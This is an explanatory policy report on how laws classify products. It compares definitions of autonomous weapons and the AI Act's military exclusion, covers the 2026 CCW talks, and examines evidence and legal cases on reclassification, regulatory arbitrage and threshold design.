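Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further input from its operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before soldiers receive them. The 2023 revision also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a set geographic area as well as a set period, or else stop or ask an operator, according to Paul Scharre's annotations for the think tank CNAS (2023). The directive deals less with missions,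 and Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US military, identified the use of these weapons as a gap in the department's policy.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition but wants much stricter rules. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) raised the concern that users don't know exactly who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, because the weapon responds to its surroundings and to a generalised target profile. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The military use of other objects can change quickly. For example, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

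The most recent definition comes from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. The group adopted the definition on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of a report. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

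The experts took years to settle the verbs in the definition. They added "identify", removed it in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it, and restored it that December. Each function added to the definition excludes more weapons from it.

### Two weapons and a piece of software

| System | US directive | ICRC | UN experts' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, a loitering munition | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
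| Phalanx, a missile-defence gun | Autonomous, but usually exempt from senior review | Autonomous, but permitted against missiles | Probably autonomous |
| Software that recommends targets | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous if a person must approve each attack |

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that carries a warhead. Its operator launches it into an area, where it searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and dives into any radar whose signal matches. The Harpy meets all three definitions because the operator chooses only a type of target and the drone finds the particular radar. The ICRC's proposals would still allow it, since a military radar is a military objective by nature and the drone does not look for people.

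A missile that homes in on radar can fall outside the definitions of autonomous weapons if the operator fires it at one particular radar. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that the missile starts to resemble a Harpy if the operator widens its search to attack any radar of that type in an area. An army could therefore reclassify a missile by changing its settings.

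The law of war provides a good reason to draw the line there, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, an operator can finish this verification before launch only if the operator, rather than the weapon, chooses the particular target.

The Phalanx gun has protected American warships since 1980, and more than 20 other countries have adopted it. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, evaluates the threat and fires without a human command. That makes it autonomous under the US directive, but it mostly avoids the extra scrutiny because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks by missiles and similar objects.

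Britain argued in 2018 that the Phalanx isn't autonomous, because it detects targets that fit its controller's parameters and doesn't select them by its own reasoning. That argument is hard to reconcile with the expert group's work this September. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if people set a class of targets and the weapon selects which ones to attack.

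A Phalanx probably qualifies despite the requirement of loss of life. The missiles it intercepts have no crew, but it can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, and the chair recorded that the test is what a system can do. The chair also recorded that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, by contrast, a provider's stated purpose can decide the category.

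The test still depends partly on use. A weapon falls outside the definition when the people planning an attack choose a "specific group of targets", and the chair gave the example of a particular formation they have identified. A ship's crew who saw six missiles coming and turned the gun on those six could argue that they had chosen the group, but they couldn't argue this if they had left the gun in automatic mode overnight. The text doesn't clearly explain how a definition based on capability can include the same gun in one case and exclude it in the other.

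### Why targeting software escapes

Israel's Habsora system reportedly combines phone records, images and location data to suggest targets, for instance by checking that a suspect's phone is at a particular address. An analyst reviews the suggestion, and someone else may carry out the strike. Software like this falls outside all three definitions because it doesn't carry out attacks itself.

One early UN draft might have covered it. In August 2024, the experts' working definition included systems that could "support the accomplishment of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging a target. By November, the experts had dropped the phrase.

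Under the September text, some targeting software could count as part of a weapon after all. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the new one refers to components "operating together". The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. Sari, who also wrote the article on EJIL: Talk!, doubts this, because sensors and analysis software can work loosely with a weapon, in combinations that change from one attack to the next. On a literal reading, a program could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can send data to one. States might then have to review the program's legality, as they do for new weapons.

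If an army connects Habsora-like software to an armed drone and includes a button for human approval, the combination presumably falls outside the definition. If the software also has a mode that skips the button, the combination is arguably capable of attacking without a person, even if nobody has switched that mode on.

The larger problem is that the classification is the same whether an officer spends an hour checking a recommendation or approves it in ten seconds. The EU is stricter about software that ranks job applicants, which it classifies as high-risk even if a recruiter can override the ranking. The same approach would cover most software that recommends targets.

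There is a decent argument for leaving targeting software out of a weapons treaty. Armies use databases, maps and weather forecasts to choose targets, and a definition that included everything that influences an attack would cover most of what a headquarters uses. But governments could write separate rules for targeting software that, for example, require armies to measure how often its suggestions are wrong and to give officers enough time to check them.

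### The AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Whether the Act applies can change when a system's use changes, and legislators explained how in the preamble.

Suppose an army has software that finds people in drone footage. If it lends the software to a rescue service after a flood, the Act applies to that use, even if the loan lasts only a week. The rescue service must make sure the software complies, though few requirements may apply, because finding flood victims is not obviously a high-risk use. If the police borrow the software and add face recognition to identify people at a protest, they face some of the Act's strictest rules. A company that sells the software to both armies and police forces must meet the Act's requirements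 from the start, but those requirements don't prevent armies from using it for military purposes.

A civilian system can also leave the Act's scope. If an army buys an ordinary chatbot and uses it to suggest targets, the Act does not cover that use, whether or not the chatbot is modified. The Act still protects the chatbot's civilian customers. Its separate duties on general-purpose models also still apply, at least for a model that is also on the civilian market, because the exclusion mentions AI systems and not models.

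It makes sense for the Act to apply according to how software is used, since the flood victims and the protesters need protection from it regardless of who first paid for it. The weak point is the term "national security", which is much vaguer than "military". A government could describe a border surveillance system as a security measure and deny that the Act applies. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case about phone and internet records, that governments can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But someone would have to know about the system before they could challenge it, and security agencies rarely disclose what software they use.

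### What governments agreed in Geneva

The CCW's 128 member countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. After overnight talks, they agreed on 21 November to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

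Delegates did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. The conference's president said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so delegates settled on "elaborate". They also left open which weapons to ban and which only to regulate.

Most governments wanted more. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report.

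Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons and argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Accounts of the last night of the UN arms conference differ on who was responsible for the failure to agree on a treaty mandate. The Guardian's report emphasised Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed opposition from both countries.

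Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and applying that rule does not require a definition of autonomy. But the law does not specifically forbid weapons that target people by matching them to a profile, the kind the International Committee of the Red Cross most wants to ban.

### Whether to agree on a definition first

People who want a treaty quickly have reason to distrust arguments about definitions. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, and it took them until 2026 to agree on one paragraph. A country that opposes any treaty can conceal its opposition for years by debating definitions, because asking what a word means sounds reasonable.

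Those who want a definition argue that a ban can't be applied without one. If governments banned "killer robots" without defining the term, the navies that use the Phalanx would say it wasn't one, and an inspector would have no text to cite against them.

A finished treaty needs a definition, but governments can commit to a ban before they agree on one. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed themselves to banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", though they had not yet agreed which ones those were. They argued about the definition while they wrote the treaty, and finished both in May 2008. The final text exempts some weapons with fewer than ten heavy submunitions that each seek a single target. The trade-off for this speed was that the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

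The November conference is also evidence that definitions didn't cause the delay. Governments had accepted a definition by consensus eleven weeks earlier, but they still couldn't agree to negotiate a treaty because a few powerful countries didn't consent. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 countries already considered the experts' work a good enough basis for negotiations.

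The consensus on the definition may also be weaker than it looks. The chair called it a "working characterization", and France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the definition was only descriptive and created no new obligations. Governments accept a definition much more easily when it has no legal consequences. If they attach a ban to paragraph 25, those that own Phalanx guns will probably want to renegotiate the definition.

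Governments would do better to give each rule its own scope. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which would include a drone that targets soldiers but not the Phalanx. A duty to test targeting software could use a wider definition, because testing a harmless program is a small burden on an army.

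## What reclassification achieves and what limits it

Most arguments about reclassifying a product are predictions. Companies promise lower prices and more competition, while critics expect injuries. The best evidence comes from ordinary medical devices such as contact lenses and ventilator tubing, because the FDA has moved many device types to a lower class since the 1980s and researchers can study the results.

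### Moving medical devices to a lower class

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares device types that the FDA reclassified between 1980 and 2015 with types it left alone. The FDA moved 12 of the types in the study, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Their makers could then usually file a 510(k) notification instead of applying for premarket approval. In a survey of mostly young companies, getting through the FDA's process cost an average of $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k). The FDA moved a larger group of low-risk types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, where makers generally need no clearance.

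Rogers used a method called difference-in-differences because patents and injury reports could have risen without reclassification. The method subtracts the change among comparison devices from the change among reclassified ones. For example, if companies filed 17 more patents a year for a reclassified type and five more for similar devices, the estimated effect would be 12 more patents a year.

The answer depends on choosing fair comparisons, so the study uses three groups:

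- **Matched types**, which the FDA never reclassified but which had similar numbers of patents, new companies or injuries in the five years before the change.
- **Intuitively similar types**, which treat similar conditions and carry similar risks.
- **Later types**, which the FDA reclassified only after the period studied, so it presumably considered them fairly safe too.

The results below use the matched types, which Rogers preferred.

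| Outcome (yearly, per device type) | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 before, 11.6 more after | 16.5 before, 10.4 more after (possibly chance) |
| New companies filing patents | 3.9 before, 6.4 more after | 7.5 before, 5.4 more after |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 1 before, 3 more after | No data |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | About 27% lower |
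| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 before, 3 more after | 0.14 before, 1.8 fewer than expected after |

The increase in innovation after a move to Class II is the most convincing result. It holds against all three comparison groups, and patents had followed trends similar to theirs in the decade before the change. Rogers estimates that companies with the least experience of FDA delays submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more.

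The fall in prices after a move to Class I is less certain. The study reports it as 32%, but that figure is a change in the logarithm of price, which corresponds to a fall of about 27%. Rogers used a language model to link device types to the medical procedures that use them. When human experts made the links, the fall was only about 13%.

Safety apparently improved after a move to Class I. The estimate of 1.8 fewer hospitalisations means that reports rose much more for the comparison devices. It can't be an absolute fall, because the reclassified device types averaged only 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year beforehand.

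Rogers attributes this improvement to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the makers of many Class II devices a legal defence against injured patients, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. This is plausible, because the improvement was greatest at large companies, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy. There was also no detectable improvement after a 2015 reclassification of devices whose makers had already lost that defence.

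The safety results for the move from Class III to Class II are more worrying than Rogers's abstract suggests. The abstract concludes that severe events did not increase, but reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year relative to each comparison group, and the rise relative to the preferred group is statistically significant. More patients may have used these devices once more companies sold them, so the risk to each patient may not have changed. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to data on procedures, which was too few to check whether this happened.

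The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported 1,000% more new manufacturers and a price drop of roughly 35% after a move to Class II. The 2025 version puts the increase in new companies at 600% and finds a price drop only after a move to Class I. The 600% increase is from a low base, with a new company entering about every two years instead of every 14. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, called the injury results in an earlier version mixed in sign and somewhat noisy.

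### How far the results carry over to adaptive software

The devices the FDA chose were established types that it considered relatively safe for their class, so the study is weak evidence about new or dangerous products.

Rogers found that moving a device type to a lower class tended to make older types safer and younger ones more dangerous. The estimated break-even age was about 30 years for a move to Class II and 63 years for a move to Class I. By then, manufacturers and regulators have usually learned how a device fails. These ages are rough because they come from fitting a straight line to varied devices, but generative AI is far younger than either.

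Age is also harder to interpret for software. The FDA approved the first program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998 and moved such programs from Class III to Class II in January 2020. But newer programs use neural networks that may fail in quite different ways from the 1998 one, and a company can replace the whole model in an update, so the product type may be less mature than its age suggests. Regulators might reasonably count a program's age from the last change that large.

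Lawsuits may also be a poorer substitute for review with AI than with contact lenses. A patient with an eye injury can keep the lens as evidence, but a patient who followed a chatbot's advice may have no record of which version gave it. Many of the companies that enter after a reclassification are small and could go bankrupt before paying damages. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their products.

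The effect on market entry probably carries over better. Software is cheap to copy and distribute, so approval is likely to make up a larger share of its total cost than it does for a spinal implant. A lower class could therefore attract even more companies, including some with poor products.

The study also provides little evidence about software that leaves the device category, because all the devices it covered stayed in that category and their makers still had to report serious injuries.

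### E-cigarettes become tobacco products

Reclassification can also put a product under a different law. Sottera, which traded as NJOY, began importing e-cigarettes into the United States in 2007. In April 2009 the FDA blocked a shipment, arguing that the product appeared to be an unapproved combination of a drug and a device. To get approval, NJOY would have had to prove that its e-cigarettes were safe and effective for their intended use, which would have been nearly impossible for nicotine sold for "smoking pleasure".

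That June, Congress gave the FDA separate powers over products made or derived from tobacco. NJOY extracted its nicotine from tobacco plants, so it argued that only the new law applied. In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. It held that the FDA could use its drug and device powers only if the seller made therapeutic claims, for example that e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. The court relied on a 2000 Supreme Court decision, which found that Congress never meant the FDA to regulate ordinary cigarettes as drug devices. Regulating them that way would have required the FDA to ban them as unsafe.

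The ruling replaced a near-ban with a law that the FDA had not yet applied to e-cigarettes. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the FDA could use its new tobacco powers, such as restricting sales and advertising, to reduce any harm. But the law at first covered only cigarettes and a few other products, and the FDA's rule extending it to e-cigarettes did not take effect until August 2016. In the meantime, the share of high school students who used e-cigarettes rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 16% in 2015, according to the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey.

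Other factors also contributed to that rise, and some adult smokers probably benefited from a less harmful alternative. But years without federal rules were a poor way to balance those interests. The FDA's *Tobacco Product Regulation* page now lists e-cigarettes among the products the agency regulates, and in 2022 the FDA authorised some NJOY products under the tobacco rules.

### Uber becomes a transport service

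Uber tried to avoid being placed in a stricter regulatory category and failed. In 2014 a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued the company for unfair competition because neither Uber nor the non-professional drivers who used its app had taxi licences. Uber argued that it was only a digital intermediary connecting drivers with passengers. EU law protects such services from many national restrictions, including requirements to get permission before starting business.

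In *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Uber provided a transport service. It noted that Uber set the maximum fare, collected the payment and exercised some control over the quality of the drivers and their cars. Without the app, the drivers would not have provided the service and passengers would not have found them.

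The ruling removed Uber's protection under EU law, so each member state could decide whether to require it to get a licence. It did not ban the company. The immediate effect was fairly small because Uber had already switched to licensed drivers in much of the EU, but it could no longer use that protection to challenge national rules in any member state.

The two courts gave very different weight to a company's own description of its product. The American court classified NJOY's product by the company's claims about it, because American law had long separated tobacco sold for pleasure from tobacco sold as treatment. The EU court gave little weight to Uber's description of itself because it looked at what the company controlled.

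### Why sharp lines attract gaming

Suppose a developer's model is close to a legal threshold. Crossing it would cost 10 million a year in compliance. Staying below it would make the model slightly worse and lose the developer 4 million a year in sales. The developer therefore saves at least 6 million a year by staying below, since the lost profit is smaller than the lost sales.

When a developer changes a model to stay under a threshold, the threshold has worked if the change removed a dangerous ability. If the developer only trained the model on slightly less data and it is about as dangerous as before, the public gets a worse product and no extra protection. A company that would lose 50 million in sales by staying under the threshold would exceed it anyway, so gaming mostly involves products that would gain little from exceeding it.

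In a 2010 Texas Law Review article, the law professor Victor Fleischer called this kind of planning regulatory arbitrage, which exploits a gap between a deal's economic substance and how the law treats it. He considered it legal and very old. In ancient Rome, some small landowners sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, then kept farming the same land. The emperor Valens banned the practice in 368.

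Fleischer identified five constraints on arbitrage: the law itself, transaction costs, professional standards, ethics and politics. In the example, the 4 million in lost sales is similar to a transaction cost, because the developer has to accept a less efficient arrangement to avoid the rules. Nvidia faced a similar constraint when it designed slower chips to fit under an export limit. The commerce secretary's threat to control any such redesign was a political constraint.

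Fleischer argued that large, well-advised and politically connected companies can avoid rules that start-ups and small businesses have to follow. Open reclassification seems to have the opposite effect, since Rogers found that it helped small and inexperienced companies most. So if a category is too strict, changing it for everyone is fairer than leaving each company to find its own way to avoid it.

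Legislators could avoid sharp lines by writing vaguer laws, but this also has a drawback. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator sets afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. Rules take more work to write because someone has to choose the right line in advance. Standards take more work to use because each person needs advice on what they mean, and each dispute needs a decision. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that come up often.

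The EU uses both rules and standards for general-purpose models. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a rule, while the test of whether a model matches the most advanced ones is closer to a standard. Rules are less attractive for AI than for traffic because legislators may have to rewrite them every few years.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, adds that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate choices. A regulator could publish a detailed list of dangerous abilities in advance, or judge each model on a single broad question. Adding detail to a compute threshold might make it match the danger better, but it would also give companies more criteria to design around.

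### Motives that look alike

Companies that want to change a product's category have different reasons, and regulators should not treat them all as cheating.

Evasion means keeping the product and its use the same while hiding one of them from the regulator. A company does this if it disclaims high-risk uses in its terms of service while quietly helping customers with them. In arbitrage, by contrast, the company usually changes something and the regulator can see the change.

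Other companies want to correct a bad category. Soft contact lenses stayed in Class III for about a decade after the FDA began considering a change, partly because the key safety data were in manufacturers' confidential applications. A company that asked for a lower class in those years was challenging an unjustified rule. But nearly every company believes its category is too strict, so a regulator needs evidence of how often the product fails. The dispute over WHOOP's blood-pressure feature was difficult because the FDA thought the company was evading regulation, while the company thought the category was wrong.

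A company may also want a stricter category because it offers legal protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that FDA premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law. An established manufacturer might therefore prefer Class III, which also keeps out competitors that can't afford approval. Such a company has a financial interest in warning that a lower class would endanger patients, though the warning may be right.

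Sometimes a company mainly wants a friendlier regulator. In *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, Henderson and Tung (2012) describe how American banks could pick their regulators before the financial crisis, which led to what they call a race to the bottom. For example, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form in 2007 and moved to an agency with a reputation for lighter supervision. Countrywide nearly collapsed later that year. Henderson and Tung propose that bank examiners instead choose the banks they regulate.

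The EU has decided to move machinery to another part of the AI Act, and there are proposals to do the same for medical devices and to soften Rule 11. Such changes could serve several of these motives at once. Manufacturers may sincerely want to avoid duplicate paperwork and also expect more sympathy from officials who specialise in their industry. Asking which dangers the new rules would leave uncovered would be more useful than arguing about motives.

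There may be good reasons for two laws to classify the same thing differently. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, gives the example of an investment that counts as debt for tax purposes but as equity under banking rules. Similarly, a Class I medical device can be a high-risk AI system because of its use. A regulator should worry more when a company tells two agencies different things about the same facts.

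### Making categories harder to game

A functional test classifies a product by what it does or controls, regardless of its label, so it would have been hard for Uber to escape the EU court's ruling by rewriting its terms of service. The drawback is uncertainty. More than three years passed between the start of the Barcelona lawsuit and the court's answer. Two years later the same court ruled that Airbnb, unlike Uber, was a digital intermediary, partly because it does not set rents. The distinction is reasonable, but a company whose business falls between the two would have to guess how a court would classify it.

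When a category combines several criteria, what it covers depends heavily on whether legislators join them with "and" or "or". If a product must exceed both of two limits to be in the category, a company can escape by staying under either one. American export officials had this problem with their first limits on AI chips. If exceeding one limit is enough, the company has to stay under both, but the category will also include more harmless products. Companies with good lawyers can also dispute each extra criterion.

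Adjustable thresholds discourage companies from designing products around the current threshold. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has to spend 5 million on a redesign to stay below the threshold, after which it saves 6 million a year. If the threshold stays the same, the redesign pays for itself in ten months. If the regulator moves it after six months, the developer has saved only 3 million and has lost 2 million overall. But the same uncertainty can deter honest companies from investing. Lobbyists also have a reason to return at every review, because a regulator that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too.

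Duties that rise gradually make each threshold less important. If crossing the first threshold cost 3 million instead of 10 million, the developer would cross it, because staying below it would still lose 4 million in sales. Legislators could impose the remaining duties at higher thresholds. Gradual duties seem the best remedy where risk also rises gradually, as it probably does with training compute. They work badly where one ability causes most of the danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen would need strong safeguards even at the lowest level. More levels also mean more paperwork and more borderline cases for regulators to check.

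### Published reasons and review by courts

Without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the US government had treated Anthropic's models fairly. But a company can use published reasons to design something just outside the category. Commercial secrecy is also an obstacle to publishing them, as the delay over contact lenses suggests. Regulators could often publish the test and a summary of the result without releasing the company's data.

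Courts can then check those reasons against the law. Under *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 case, American courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may still give weight to an agency's expertise, especially if it has interpreted the law consistently, and Congress can still explicitly leave a choice to the agency. The Court left earlier rulings based on *Chevron* in place.

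In 2024 the FDA issued a rule confirming that tests that laboratories design and run themselves are medical devices. In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule, citing *Loper Bright* and finding that such tests are professional services. The FDA might have had a better chance under *Chevron* deference, which *Loper Bright* ended, though deference never guaranteed a win. The FDA asked for it in the e-cigarette case, and the D.C. Circuit found that the case didn't depend on it.

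*Loper Bright* probably changes less for the FDA's guidance on clinical software, because courts had rarely given full deference to nonbinding documents. The agency could still find it harder to defend a strict reading that it has recently changed. If a company sued over the meaning of a "pattern" of sensor readings, for example, the judge would interpret the word independently. Judges can still defer on questions of fact, such as how often a device gives false readings.

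*Loper Bright* helps companies challenge strict classifications more than it helps the public challenge lenient ones. Since a 1985 Supreme Court case, American courts have generally refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce a rule. A company could sue if the FDA classified its app as a medical device, but a patient would struggle to sue if the FDA chose not to regulate the app. The ruling also has less effect on export controls, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

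Court review is slow, and judges may know little about the technology. Different courts can reach opposite conclusions, as they did on whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. A preliminary injunction, like the one at issue in NJOY's case, can reduce the harm from delay by suspending an agency's decision until the case ends. A company can then keep selling its product, but if the agency turns out to be right, the public will have been exposed to the danger.
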